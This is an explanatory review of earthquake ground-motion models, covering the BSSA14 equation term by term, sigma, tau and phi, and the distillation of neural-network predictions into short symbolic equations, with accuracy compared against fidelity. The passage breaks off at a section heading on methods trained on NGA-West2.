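# Turning a neural network into a ground-motion equation: accuracy, surviving terms and faithfulness

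## Ground-motion models, neural networks and the meaning of distillation

A ground-motion model predicts how strongly the ground will shake at a site, given the earthquake's size and its distance from the site. Engineers use such models to decide what shaking a building, a bridge or a dam should withstand. Most are equations. Each term stands for a physical effect, such as the weakening of waves as they travel, and seismologists fit the coefficients to recordings of past earthquakes. *Physics Symbolic Learner for Discovering Ground-Motion Models Via NGA-West2 Database* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of nearly a thousand models published since 1964.

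Neural networks can also make the same prediction from the same recordings. They don't require anyone to choose the form of an equation beforehand, and they sometimes fit slightly better. But a network's individual parameters have no physical meaning, and an engineer who must defend a design value wants to know where it comes from. One remedy is to train a network and then look for a short equation that reproduces its predictions. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation, a word some seismologists also use for different work.

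### What a ground-motion model predicts

A ground-motion model predicts an intensity measure, which is one number that summarizes a recording. Peak ground acceleration (PGA) is the largest acceleration in the recording, usually in units of g, the acceleration of gravity. Peak ground velocity (PGV) is the largest velocity. Spectral acceleration (PSA) at a period of one second, for example, is roughly the largest acceleration that the shaking would cause in a damped, pendulum-like oscillator that swings once a second. The oscillator is a crude model of a building.

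Ground-motion models usually have four or five inputs. Magnitude measures the size of the earthquake. Distance can be measured in more than one way, because a large earthquake breaks a surface tens of kilometres long. Rupture distance is the straight-line distance from the site to the nearest part of that surface. Joyner-Boore distance is the horizontal distance from the site to the nearest point of the area directly above the rupture. A house directly above the top edge of a rupture that begins 8 km down therefore has a rupture distance of 8 km and a Joyner-Boore distance of zero. VS30, the average speed of shear waves in the top 30 metres of ground, measures the stiffness of the site. A VS30 of 200 m/s indicates soft soil, which tends to amplify shaking, and 760 m/s indicates something close to rock.

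Fault type describes how the two sides of a fault moved. In a normal earthquake the upper block slides down the fault, in a reverse earthquake it moves up, and in a strike-slip earthquake the sides pass each other horizontally. Sreenath, Gatti and Jehel (2025), in *Breaking the Black Box*, determine the type from the rake, the angle of slip on the fault plane. A rake between 30 and 150 degrees means reverse, one between −150 and −30 degrees means normal, and any other value means strike-slip. Sedaghati and Pezeshk (2023), in *Machine learning–based ground motion models for shallow crustal earthquakes*, tried fault type as an input, found it statistically insignificant and dropped it, but kept the depth to the top of the rupture.

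Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, teaches the subject with an equation that Cornell and colleagues proposed in 1979. It is obsolete, but it fits on one line:

ln PGA = −0.152 + 0.859 *M* − 1.803 ln(*R* + 25)

Here *M* is magnitude and *R* is distance in kilometres. The prediction rises with magnitude and falls with distance, and the 25 inside the logarithm stops it from growing without limit as the distance approaches zero. For a magnitude 6.5 earthquake at 10 km, the right-hand side is −0.98, which corresponds to 0.38 g. Modern equations, such as the one Boore and colleagues published in 2014, have many more terms.

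Ground-motion equations predict the logarithm of shaking because the effects multiply. A soft site might make weak shaking 1.5 times as strong in any earthquake. In logarithms, that factor becomes a fixed amount to add, so each effect can have its own term. The recordings also scatter by factors, and Baker explains that their logarithms form a bell curve around the prediction. The mean of the logarithms then corresponds to the median shaking, which half the recordings exceed.

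An error in natural-log units corresponds to a ratio. An error of 0.1 is a factor of 1.11 (*e* to the power 0.1), so if the true value is 0.40 g, a model that is 0.1 too high predicts 0.44 g. An error of 0.3 is a factor of 1.35, which would give 0.54 g, and an error of 0.7 is a factor of 2.01, which would give 0.81 g. Some papers use base-10 logarithms instead, where an error of 0.3 is a factor of about two.

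### Sigma, tau and phi

Shaking can vary widely among sites at similar distances from the same rupture. Baker notes that in the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, sites between 1 and 3 km from the rupture recorded spectral accelerations at a period of one second from 0.15 g to more than 1 g. A ground-motion model must therefore give a standard deviation as well as a median. Seismologists call this standard deviation sigma and divide it into two parts, because recordings of the same earthquake tend to fall on the same side of the prediction.

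Suppose two earthquakes, A and B, each shake three stations. The residual at a station is the recorded minus the predicted log shaking, so a positive residual means the model predicted too little. An earthquake's average residual is the part its three recordings share. Subtracting this average from each residual leaves the part specific to that station.

| Earthquake | Station | Residual | Shared part | Remainder |
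|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| A | 2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| A | 3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| B | 4 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| B | 5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | 6 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Earthquake A shook the ground about 35% harder than its magnitude would suggest, perhaps because the fault released its stress more abruptly than usual, and earthquake B shook it correspondingly less. Tau is the typical size of this shared part, here 0.3. Phi is the typical size of the remainder, which reflects the path of the waves and the ground under each station. Here phi is 0.5, the root mean square of the six remainders. Since the two parts are independent, their squares add, so sigma is the square root of 0.09 + 0.25, or 0.58. With real data, seismologists make the same split using mixed-effects regression, which accounts for some earthquakes having few recordings.

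Sedaghati and Pezeshk did this for 14,518 recordings of 285 earthquakes from NGA-West2, a worldwide database used by many modern models. For PGA they found a tau of 0.30 and a phi of 0.65. These combine to a sigma of 0.72 (their table lists 0.73), so a typical recording differs from the median prediction by a factor of about two. Baker doubts that such scatter can be reduced much, because a few numbers like magnitude and distance cannot describe a complicated rupture or the rock that the waves cross. A network with the same inputs has the same limit, so the differences in accuracy between networks and equations are often small compared with sigma.

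Most of these predictions are used in probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA). The analyst lists the earthquake sources around a site, estimates how often each produces earthquakes of each magnitude, and works out how far from the site they would occur. For every combination of magnitude and distance, the ground-motion model gives the probability that the shaking exceeds a chosen level; in the 1979 equation, with its sigma of 0.57, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake at 10 km has a 4.3% chance of exceeding 1 g. Weighting these probabilities by the earthquake rates and adding them up gives the yearly rate at which shaking at the site exceeds that level, and repeating the sum for other levels gives a hazard curve. *Modelling seismic ground motion and its uncertainty in different tectonic contexts* (Weatherill, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) describes how such curves are used in Europe to produce maps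 for building codes, design spectra and, with data on buildings and their occupants, estimates of economic loss and deaths. The sum includes large earthquakes at short distances, for which few recordings exist, so a model's predictions for them matter more than their share of the data would suggest.

### Networks and formula searches

A feedforward neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each node in the first layer multiplies each input by its own weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve. The nodes in the next layer do the same with the first layer's results, and the last node returns the predicted log shaking. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to shrink the squared differences between predictions and recordings.

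The network that Sedaghati and Pezeshk chose is small, with four inputs, a layer of eight nodes and a layer of four, giving 81 weights and constants for each intensity measure. It could be written out as an equation on one page, but no group of weights in that equation would be the distance term, because every input mixes with all the others in each node of the first layer. Sreenath and colleagues say this mixing is why fully connected networks are hard to interpret. The equation that people want from a network therefore has to be short and have recognisable terms.

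Symbolic regression uses a computer to find short equations. Ordinary regression adjusts the coefficients of a formula that somebody has chosen, whereas symbolic regression also searches for the formula. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes how PySR, a widely used program, does this. PySR keeps several populations of candidate formulas and stores each formula as a tree, with a node for every number, variable and operation. The 1979 equation above has twelve nodes. The program draws a few candidates at random, usually picks the one with the best combination of fit and brevity, and makes a copy in which it changes, adds or removes a node, or swaps a branch with another formula. Occasionally it simplifies the formulas, tunes their constants and moves some of them between populations.

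The output lists the best formula found at each length, and someone must still choose one. PySR's default rule scores each formula by how far the logarithm of the error falls per added node. Halving the error therefore scores 0.35 if it takes two extra nodes and 0.07 if it takes ten.

Such a search is not guaranteed to find the best formula. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. The result also depends on chance. *Symbolic Emulators for Cosmology* (2025), which uses a similar program, warns that a rerun on the same data with a different random seed could produce a different expression, better or worse. A term that appears in one run is therefore weak evidence of anything until it also appears in others.

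### Three routes to an equation

Papers on ground motion describe three kinds of work in similar language. They differ in what the equation is supposed to match.

An equation can also be fitted directly to the recordings. Chen and colleagues compiled a library of candidate terms, such as magnitude, its square, its logarithm and several functions of distance. An algorithm then estimated all the coefficients and set the small ones to zero until a short equation for some 15,000 recordings remained. Their abstract says that the algorithm serves to "distill" a concise description of ground motion, but the equation was not derived from a neural network, which the paper includes only for comparison.

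One can also build a network whose parts are the terms of an equation. Sreenath and colleagues gave magnitude, distance, site stiffness and the other inputs separate pathways that meet only in a final sum, so one can plot each input's contribution. The plots show curves rather than formulas, but the network has the structure of a ground-motion equation from the start, so there is no second model to compare with it.

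The symbolic neural network of Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Physics-guided symbolic neural network reveals optimal functional forms describing ground motions*, lies somewhere between these two. In networks of this kind, as Sreenath and colleagues describe them, the nodes perform algebraic operations, and a penalty during training removes the connections that contribute little, until an explicit equation is left. The network is trained on recordings, so training is a search for an equation in the data, and the resulting equation is the trained network itself rather than an approximation to it.

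Distillation in the strict sense needs two models. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Dhar, Fong and Motani (2025) first train a network *f*, the teacher, on the data. They then replace every recorded value with the network's prediction and run symbolic regression on those predictions to obtain a formula *g*, the student. For inputs *x* with recorded value *y*, distillation minimises the sum of [*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)]², whereas symbolic regression run directly on the recordings minimises the sum of [*y* − *g*(*x*)]².

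Training the student equation on the network's predictions *f*(*x*) instead of the recorded values *y* has two advantages. Recordings scatter by a factor of two, while the network's predictions have no scatter. Recordings also exist only where there were earthquakes and instruments, while the network returns a value for any input. Craven and Shavlik used this second advantage decades ago in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, where they extracted decision trees (nested yes-or-no questions) from networks and generated extra inputs where they needed more data to build the tree. The drawback is that the student also learns the network's mistakes, including any errors at magnitudes and distances where the network had no data.

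The route also determines what a missing term can mean. If a search of the recordings returns an equation without anelastic attenuation, the loss of energy to the rock, then either the recordings do not show the effect clearly or the search missed it. If a distilled equation lacks that term, it is also possible that the network learned the effect but the equation failed to reproduce it. Checking this requires comparing the equation with the network.

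### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is how close an equation's predictions are to recorded shaking, and fidelity is how close they are to the predictions of the network that the equation is meant to represent. *Am I Building a White Box Agent* traces this distinction to a 1995 list of criteria for extracting rules from networks, which includes both. For log shaking, the natural measure of accuracy is the root mean square difference between the recordings and the equation's predictions, and the natural measure of fidelity is the root mean square difference between the network's predictions and the equation's. A fidelity figure means little without the range of inputs used to compute it, since an equation can match a network closely at 50 km and poorly at 5 km.

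A hypothetical example shows how an equation's fidelity to a network can differ from its accuracy. A network trained on few recordings from within 5 km of a large rupture predicts 0.80 g there, but the median of the recordings from a new earthquake is 0.40 g. An equation distilled from the network gives 0.82 g. It is very faithful to the network, differing by only 0.02 natural log units, but it differs from the recordings by 0.72, a factor of about two. A seismologist who has never seen the network writes an equation by hand that gives 0.42 g. This equation is within 0.05 of the recordings and 0.64 away from the network, so it is accurate but useless as an account of the network. A hazard analyst should use the hand-written equation, but someone trying to find out what is wrong with the network needs the distilled one.

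Accuracy and fidelity also differ in real results, though less dramatically. On a heart-disease data set, Craven and Shavlik's tree was right in 81.8% of test cases and agreed with its network in 94.1%. In recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the tree was right in 87.6% of cases but agreed with the network in only 85.7%. Authors do not always distinguish the two measures. Dhar and colleagues, for example, describe the failure of ordinary distillation as poor predictive accuracy in their abstract and as low fidelity in their introduction.

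Greater fidelity to the teacher and greater accuracy do not reliably go together. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained image-classifying networks to imitate teachers of identical design, so that a perfect match was possible in principle. On simple handwritten digits, the student agreed with the teacher more than 99% of the time. On a harder set of photographs, agreement was far lower, and as extra training images brought the student closer to the teacher, its accuracy fell. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small data sets, students closer to their teachers did gain more from distillation, though none matched them perfectly. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between agreement with the teacher and performance. A ground-motion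 network with four inputs is far simpler to imitate than any of these, so the difficulty may not carry over in full, but fidelity still needs to be measured separately from accuracy.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because two good models will agree anyway. Stanton and colleagues point out that a classifier that is right 75% of the time and another that is right 95% of the time must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if neither was trained on the other's output. To check for this, they distil a second student from an independent teacher and see whether it agrees with the original teacher as well as the first student does. If it does, the agreement comes from shared accuracy and not from imitation. Similarly, any sound equation fitted to the NGA-West2 recordings will lie fairly close to any sound network trained on them, so a distilled equation should count as faithful to its network only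 if it lies closer than an equation fitted directly to the recordings.

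## The Boore et al. (2014) equation: how a ground-motion formula is built and checked

The aim of turning a network into an equation is to get something like the equations that seismologists write by hand. *NGA-West2 Equations for Predicting PGA, PGV, and 5% Damped PSA* (Boore, Stewart and colleagues, 2014) presents a widely used one, usually called BSSA14 after its four authors. BSSA14 predicts PGA, PGV and spectral acceleration at periods from 0.01 to 10 seconds for shallow earthquakes in active regions such as California, Italy and Japan. The team used about 16,000 of the more than 21,000 recordings in the NGA-West2 database, according to their longer and slightly earlier account, *NGA-West2 Equations for Predicting Response Spectral Accelerations for Shallow Crustal Earthquakes* (Boore, Stewart and colleagues, 2013).

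### The terms and the physics behind them

The equation is a sum:

ln *Y* = source + path + site

*Y* is the intensity measure. The source term depends on magnitude and fault type. It is a quadratic up to a "hinge" magnitude *M*ₕ and a straight line above it:

source = *e* + *e*₄(*M* − *M*ₕ) + *e*₅(*M* − *M*ₕ)², for *M* up to *M*ₕ

source = *e* + *e*₆(*M* − *M*ₕ), for larger *M*

The constant *e* has separate values for strike-slip, normal, reverse and unspecified faults. The change of slope at the hinge represents saturation. A larger earthquake breaks a longer fault, but a site beside the fault gets most of its rapid shaking from the nearest stretch, so the extra length prolongs the shaking more than it strengthens it. Slow shaking keeps growing with magnitude, so the coefficient *e*₆ rises from −0.17 for PGA to +1.07 at a period of ten seconds, and the hinge moves from magnitude 5.5 to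 6.2. Boore and colleagues settled on this shape after many trials rather than deriving it from theory, and chose the hinge by looking at plots.

The path term describes how shaking weakens with distance:

path = [*c*₁ + *c*₂(*M* − 4.5)] ln *R* + *c*₃(*R* − 1), where *R* = √(RJB² + *h*²)

RJB is the Joyner-Boore distance in kilometres. The logarithmic term describes geometric spreading. Waves from a point in uniform rock spread over an ever larger sphere, and their amplitude falls as 1/*R*, which would make the bracket −1. For PGA, *c*₁ is −1.134 and *c*₂ is +0.192, so shaking from large earthquakes falls off more slowly. Boore and colleagues give two likely reasons. Farther from the nearest part of a long fault, waves from its other parts offset some of the loss. Shaking also stretches out in time as it travels, which lowers its peaks, and this matters more for a small earthquake, whose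 shaking starts out brief.

The *c*₃ term represents anelastic attenuation. Rock absorbs some energy in every cycle of a wave, so rapid shaking, which has more cycles per kilometre, loses the most energy over a given distance. At 100 km this term reduces PGA by 55% but spectral acceleration at a period of one second by only 11%, and *c*₃ is zero at two seconds. The length *h*, 4.5 km for PGA, keeps *R* above zero for a site directly over the fault and flattens the curve at short distances. The 25 in the 1979 equation had the same effects.

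The site term corrects for the ground under the station:

site = *c* ln(VS30/760) + *f*₂ ln[(*P* + 0.1)/0.1] + basin

*f*₂ = *f*₄[exp(*f*₅(VS30 − 360)) − exp(400 *f*₅)]

Waves slow down and grow when they pass from rock into softer ground, so *c* is negative and the linear part is positive wherever VS30 is below 760 m/s. Above a limiting speed, 1,500 m/s for PGA, stiffer ground makes no further difference. In the second, nonlinear part, *P* is the median PGA, in g, that the equation predicts for rock at the same place. Soft soil loses stiffness and absorbs energy when the shaking is strong, so this part becomes more negative as *P* rises and as the soil gets softer. At 760 m/s and above, *f*₂ is zero.

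VS30 describes only the top 30 metres, while a sedimentary basin can be kilometres deep and resonate at long periods. The basin part therefore compares the depth at which shear waves reach 1 km/s with the depth typical of sites with the same VS30. Sediments deeper than that raise the prediction, by at most 23% at a period of one second and a factor of two at ten seconds. At periods below 0.65 seconds, the basin part is zero.

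### One prediction, term by term

This example uses a magnitude 6.5 strike-slip earthquake and a soft site (VS30 of 200 m/s) at a Joyner-Boore distance of 10 km. The coefficients come from GEM Foundation's *Source code for openquake.hazardlib.gsim.boore_2014*, part of a free program for hazard calculations. *R* is the square root of 100 + 20.25, or 10.97 km.

| Term | Calculation | Natural log | Factor |
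|---|---|---|---|
| Fault type | *e* for strike-slip | +0.486 | 1.63 |
| Magnitude | −0.1662 × (6.5 − 5.5) | −0.166 | 0.85 |
| Geometric spreading | (−1.134 + 0.1917 × 2) × ln 10.97 | −1.798 | 0.17 |
| Anelastic attenuation | −0.008088 × 9.97 | −0.081 | 0.92 |
| Prediction for rock | sum | −1.559 | 0.21 g |
| Linear site effect | −0.600 × ln(200/760) | +0.801 | 2.23 |
| Nonlinear site effect | −0.451 × ln(0.310/0.1) | −0.511 | 0.60 |
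| Prediction for soft soil | sum | −1.269 | 0.28 g |

The soft soil would more than double weak shaking, but here the nonlinear part cancels most of that increase, so shaking at the soft site is only 34% stronger than on rock. The 1979 equation, which has no site term, gave 0.38 g for the same magnitude at 10 km.

The equation's predictions also show saturation. On rock at 10 km, it gives 0.025 g for magnitude 4.5, 0.16 g for 5.5, 0.21 g for 6.5 and 0.28 g for 7.5. Going from magnitude 4.5 to 5.5 multiplies the shaking by about six, and each later step multiplies it by about 1.3.

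The scatter in BSSA14 for PGA on rock at this magnitude and distance has a tau of 0.348 and a phi of 0.495. These combine to a sigma of 0.61, so about two-thirds of recordings should lie between 0.11 and 0.39 g. For earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 and below, sigma is 0.80. Sedaghati and Pezeshk's single figure of about 0.72, for a network trained on the same database, falls between the two. On very soft soil, phi drops to 0.425 because nonlinear soil amplifies weak shaking and reduces strong shaking, which brings the recordings closer together.

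### Fitting in phases

Boore and colleagues worked in three phases, although a regression program could in principle estimate all these coefficients at once. Before they ran the main regression, they fixed the coefficients that the full data set could not determine reliably.

Boore et al. also had to discard recordings. Many older instruments start recording only when the shaking is strong enough, so at long distances the database contains too many stations where the shaking was unusually strong. Fitting all the recordings would make shaking appear to weaken more slowly with distance than it does. The team therefore set a maximum distance for each magnitude and type of recording, and dropped any earthquake with fewer than four usable recordings within 80 km.

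In the first phase they estimated *c*₃ from Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 and below. These are plentiful, their faults are small enough to treat roughly as points, and they seldom shake soil hard enough to make its response nonlinear. They sorted the earthquakes into bins half a magnitude wide and fitted a spreading slope and a *c*₃ in each. The slope changed with magnitude but *c*₃ hardly did, as expected of a property of the rock, and they kept *c*₃ fixed from then on.

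The site coefficients came from a companion study by Seyhan and Stewart, which used recordings and computer simulations of soil. The researchers refined the two studies in turn, using the latest results of each to improve the other. Boore and colleagues note in the 2013 report that they took the values of the coefficient *f*₅ from a 2008 model by Chiou and Youngs.

The second phase, the main regression, had two stages. The first stage fitted the path term while giving each earthquake its own average level, so that an unusually strong earthquake could not distort the slope with distance. The second stage fitted the source term to those averages. Magnitude appears in both terms, through *c*₂ and the *e* coefficients, and at first so much of its effect went into the path term that predicted shaking grew unrealistically little with magnitude. On a colleague's suggestion, the team refitted the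 path term using only recordings within 80 km, which stabilised the result.

They did this separately for every period, so the coefficients jumped from one period to the next, especially above two seconds, where there are fewer recordings. These jumps would put kinks in the spectrum that have no physical basis. To remove them, they first smoothed *h*, then refitted the other coefficients and replaced each with its average over eleven neighbouring periods.

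In the last phase, the team used mixed-effects regression to split the residuals into an overall offset, an offset for each earthquake and a remainder for each recording. The regression treats the earthquakes' offsets as draws from a bell curve, so the offset for an earthquake with three recordings is shrunk more toward zero than the offset for one with three hundred. This phase produced tau and phi. It was also the main check on the equation, because the team could look for trends in the earthquakes' offsets against magnitude and fault type, and in the remainders against distance and VS30.

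### Twenty-seven coefficients or 2,889

BSSA14 fits on a page but has many coefficients. Each row of GEM Foundation's table has 27, of which 19 determine the median and eight the scatter. By comparison, the 1979 equation has four numbers for the median, and Sedaghati and Pezeshk's network has 81. A single BSSA14 prediction needs only some of the 19. The rock prediction above used seven, and the soft-site prediction used those seven and three more.

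Each intensity measure has its own row of coefficients. *bssa_2014_coeffs* (2024), a copy of the published table for a statistics program, has 107 rows of 27 coefficients, or 2,889 in total. Kalkan and Graizer (2022), in *Ground-Motion Predictions for California*, give the same total and criticize the equation for it. Their own equation has only 31 coefficients because it treats the spectrum as one continuous curve and doesn't need a new set for every period. They tested both equations, and a third with 1,008 coefficients, on 975 Californian recordings from within 80 km and found similar standard deviations for all three.

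The comparison somewhat overstates the difference. Averaging over eleven periods makes neighbouring rows depend on each other, so BSSA14 has far fewer than 2,889 independent numbers. It also covers nonlinear soil, which Kalkan and Graizer's equation leaves out. Still, a distilled equation with ten terms could be unwieldy if every period needed different ones, so both the number of terms and the number of coefficients over all periods are worth reporting.

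### Checking signs and limits

When people call an equation auditable, they mainly mean that they can check each term against what they know. The simplest check is the sign of each coefficient. Shaking should weaken with distance and usually strengthen with magnitude, so a coefficient with the wrong sign needs an explanation.

For PGA above magnitude 5.5, the source and path terms in BSSA14 together always rise with magnitude, although *e*₆ by itself seems to fail this test. A negative *e*₆ makes the source term fall as earthquakes get larger, which seismologists call oversaturation and some would reject. Boore and colleagues had forced *e*₆ to be positive in their 2008 model, but in BSSA14 they left its sign free and explained why the full equation still rises with magnitude. An extra unit of magnitude lowers the source term by 0.166 but raises the path term by 0.192 ln *R*. The two changes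 cancel at an *R* of 2.4 km. Since *R* can never be less than *h*, which is 4.5 km, the sum rises by at least 0.12 per unit of magnitude.

The equation's magnitude limits matter because hazard calculations use it where data are scarce. Boore et al. (2014) recommend it up to magnitude 8.5 for strike-slip and reverse earthquakes, although the largest in the data is 7.9, after comparing the extrapolation with simulations. For normal-fault earthquakes, they recommend it only up to magnitude 7. The data included too few of these to estimate how their shaking grows with magnitude, so the equation uses the same magnitude curve for all fault types.

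The coefficients also need checking, because an analyst could easily copy the wrong value. For PGA, the table in the 2013 report gives *c* as −0.515, while GEM Foundation's code, which implements the 2014 article, uses −0.600. The older value lowers the predicted PGA at the example's soft site from 0.28 g to 0.25 g.

### Correcting one term for one region

Boore and colleagues plotted the remainders against distance for the whole data set and found no trend out to 400 km, even though *c*₃ came from California alone. In separate plots for each region, the remainders were flat in California, New Zealand and Taiwan. They drifted downwards with distance in Japan and Italy, which means that shaking weakened faster than predicted, and upwards in China and Turkey.

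A straight-line drift with distance has the same shape as the anelastic part of the path term. The team fitted a line to the remainders beyond 25 km in each group of countries and added its slope, called Δ*c*₃, to *c*₃, leaving the rest of the equation unchanged. At 200 km, this correction raises the predicted PGA by 77% in China and Turkey and lowers it by 40% in Japan and Italy. At 10 km, it makes almost no difference. In a fully connected network, no single weight controls distance, so a similar repair would require retraining the network or adding a correction outside it.

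The team also used the same plots to decide which terms to leave out. The remainders had no trend with VS30, and the offsets for earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above had no trend with rupture depth. In 13 pairs of main shocks and their aftershocks, the aftershocks were on average no further from the prediction than the main shocks. The team therefore added neither a depth term nor an aftershock term. They also left some trends uncorrected. For example, large reverse-fault earthquakes in California appear to shake harder at a period of one second than the equation predicts, but the team wanted a model for worldwide use and did not make a Californian version.

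The regional correction does less well on the sign test. In the 2013 tables, *c*₃ plus Δ*c*₃ is positive for China and Turkey at every period from 0.65 seconds up, which would mean that the rock there adds energy to passing waves. For most earthquakes the spreading term outweighs this, so the prediction still falls with distance. But at a period of ten seconds, the predicted shaking from a magnitude 8 earthquake reaches a minimum near 260 km and is about 9% higher at 400 km, the edge of the recommended range. Few buildings respond to such slow shaking, so this probably does little practical harm. The error takes only a few minutes to find from the coefficients, but it would be easy to miss in a network.

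### Terms that trade off

The positive coefficient shows that the anelastic term is compensating for errors in the spreading term, not that Chinese rock generates energy. China's recordings come largely from the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, and Boore and colleagues point out that some of its stations stand on old, stable crust, where waves lose less energy. Because the spreading slope was taken from the worldwide data, only the anelastic term could adjust for this difference.

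The two terms are hard to separate anywhere. Both fall with distance, one along a curve and the other along a line, and with scattered data a regression can't firmly distinguish a steeper slope from more curvature. For example, the PGA coefficients at magnitude 6.5 give a spreading slope of −0.75 and a *c*₃ of −0.0081. If the slope is changed to −1.00 and *c*₃ to −0.0023, and the constant is adjusted, the new curve stays within 3% of the old one between 20 and 80 km. Individual recordings of one earthquake typically differ from either curve by a factor of 1.6. Yet the loss attributed to the rock is three and a half times as large in the original version as in the new one. The choice matters for distant sites, because the two predictions differ by a factor of 1.6 at 200 km.

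*Criteria for selecting and adjusting ground-motion models for specific target regions* (Cotton, Scherbaum and colleagues, 2006) warned against reading the anelastic coefficient as a property of the crust. Analysts often assume a spreading slope from theory and fit the anelastic term to the remaining decay. Several published regressions that assumed 1/*R* decay implied that waves gain energy as they travel. Boore and colleagues seem to agree with this warning, since they write of "apparent" geometric spreading and "apparent" anelastic attenuation throughout.

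Other coefficients depend heavily on a few events, which you can't tell from reading the equation. When the team repeated the fit without the Wenchuan earthquake, predictions at short periods hardly changed, but at a period of ten seconds those for the largest reverse-fault earthquakes rose by a factor of up to 1.7. The team kept the earthquake in the data because they saw no good reason to exclude it.

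So a readable term is not always well determined. If an equation obtained from a network has an anelastic coefficient half that of BSSA14, the network may still have learned the same decay with distance, with more of it in the spreading term. Comparing the whole path term over a range of distances is therefore a fairer test of the equation than comparing coefficients one by one.

### Choosing among published equations

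Hazard analysts rarely rely on a single equation. They use several and give each a weight, to reflect their uncertainty about which is right, and with hundreds to choose from they need rules. Cotton and colleagues propose starting with every available model and looking for reasons to reject it. Otherwise, they argue, analysts will pick the regions and authors they already know. One would reject a model that

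1. comes from the wrong tectonic setting, such as a subduction zone when the hazard is from shallow crustal faults;
2. has not appeared in an international peer-reviewed journal;
3. lacks adequate documentation of the model or its data;
4. has a more recent replacement;
5. doesn't cover the frequencies that engineers need;
6. has an unsuitable functional form;
7. rests on an unsuitable regression method or unsuitable coefficients.

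The authors admit that the last two are vague. They mention models with too many parameters, careless treatment of magnitude, and data in which magnitude and distance are so closely correlated that a one-stage regression confuses their effects. Four years later, *On the Selection of Ground-Motion Prediction Equations for Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Bommer, Douglas and colleagues, 2010) recalled the earlier paper's conclusion that criteria should not be tied to the state of the art, so that they can adapt as databases and models develop.

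The sixth criterion is difficult to apply to a network, because a network has no functional form to inspect in the usual sense. A distilled equation does have one, but it is fitted to the network's predictions, so adequate documentation would also have to cover the network and its training data.

One can also judge a model by how its predictions change with magnitude, distance and structural period. Stewart, Douglas and colleagues compared candidate equations this way in *Selection of Ground Motion Prediction Equations for the Global Earthquake Model*. The method also works for neural networks, since it needs only predictions, but it doesn't identify which coefficient to change when the predictions look wrong.

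Models can also be compared by how well they fit recordings, but the result can depend on which recordings are used. *Measuring the Performance of Ground-Motion Models* (Mak, Cotton and Schorlemmer, 2017) compared two of BSSA14's predecessors, from 1997 and 2008. Its score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the 1997 model is more often the better of the two. The score was 0.72 on 123 recordings from earthquakes before 1997, many of which had been used to fit the 1997 model, but −0.83 on 264 recordings that neither model had used. Anyone comparing a network with an equation faces the same problem, and a network with more parameters has more scope to fit its own training data.

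### The successor under development

The replacement for BSSA14 was well advanced but unfinished in mid-2026. *Evolution of the BSSA14 GMM for the NGA-West3 Project* (Buckreis, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026), posted in July with Boore and Stewart among its authors, describes it as work in progress by one of six teams, with several parts still to be refined. The new database is much larger. *Overview of the NGA-West3 Ground Motion Database* (2024) gives a total of about 116,000 ground motions, with more than 150,000 expected by the end of the project.

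The new form is still a sum of source, path and site terms, but each has changed. The source term now includes the depth to the top of the rupture, which the 2014 team had tested and left out. The constant, the anelastic coefficient and the effect of VS30 now vary by region, where BSSA14 adjusted only the anelastic coefficient. The near-source length *h*, a single number per period in BSSA14, now depends on magnitude and rupture depth as well:

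log₁₀ *h* = *h*₀ + *h*₁(*M* − *M*b) / max(3, depth), for *M* below *M*b

Above the magnitude *M*b, *h* stays constant. The team is also building a matching model for Fourier amplitudes, which directly measure the strength of each frequency in the shaking and relate more closely to the physics of the source.

Geometric spreading now has two slopes, which meet at 50 km. In 2006, Cotton and colleagues gave a physical reason for such a break. Close to an earthquake, the strongest waves travel directly up to the site, but from about 50 km strong reflections from the base of the crust also arrive, and shaking weakens more slowly for the next 50 km or so. BSSA14 has a single slope at each magnitude, so its other distance terms had to account for some of this effect. The new anelastic coefficient will therefore not be directly comparable with the old *c*₃, even where the rock and the recordings are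 the same.

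## Fully connected networks trained on earthquake records

Boore and colleagues chose the functional form of every term in BSSA14 before they fitted its coefficients. If a form is wrong, the equation will miss patterns that a fully connected network could learn from the same recordings. Comparing the two kinds of model therefore provides an estimate of how much accuracy is lost by fixing the form in advance. In the best-documented test on earthquakes not used to build either model, the loss was close to zero. The largest reported gains for machine learning come from comparisons with older equations that had not been refitted to the new data.

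### A European network from 2014

Derras, Bard and Cotton published a neural-network ground-motion model for Europe and the Middle East in 2014. Four other teams published models in the same journal issue, two of which were ordinary regression equations. All five models used recordings from an archive called RESORCE, and Douglas, Akkar and colleagues (2014) compared them in *Comparisons among the five ground-motion models developed using RESORCE*. Each team selected about a thousand recordings by its own rules. The neural network used 1,088 recordings from 320 earthquakes.

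Fitting the data without a fixed formula did not reduce the network's scatter. Its sigma for PGA is 0.71 in natural log units, and four of the five models, including both regression equations, had similar sigmas. These were about 0.1 higher than the sigmas of equations fitted mainly to recordings from California and Taiwan. Douglas and colleagues rejected the explanation that European formulas were too simple, because the models without a formula had the same excess.

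The medians differed more, often by a factor of two for the same earthquake and site, except near magnitude 6, where the data are plentiful. The network learned some physical effects without explicit terms for them, such as the weaker amplification of strong shaking on soft ground. But it predicted stronger shaking from normal faults than from reverse faults, the opposite of the usual finding. Only 93 of its recordings came from reverse-fault earthquakes, and Douglas and colleagues advised against using its fault-type effect.

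Fitting one of the equations to the same archive caused similar trouble, which its developers could correct term by term. They dropped the anelastic attenuation term because its coefficient took a physically impossible value. A cubic term in magnitude made predicted shaking decrease above magnitude 7.25, so they chose another form.

### Four methods trained on NGA-West2

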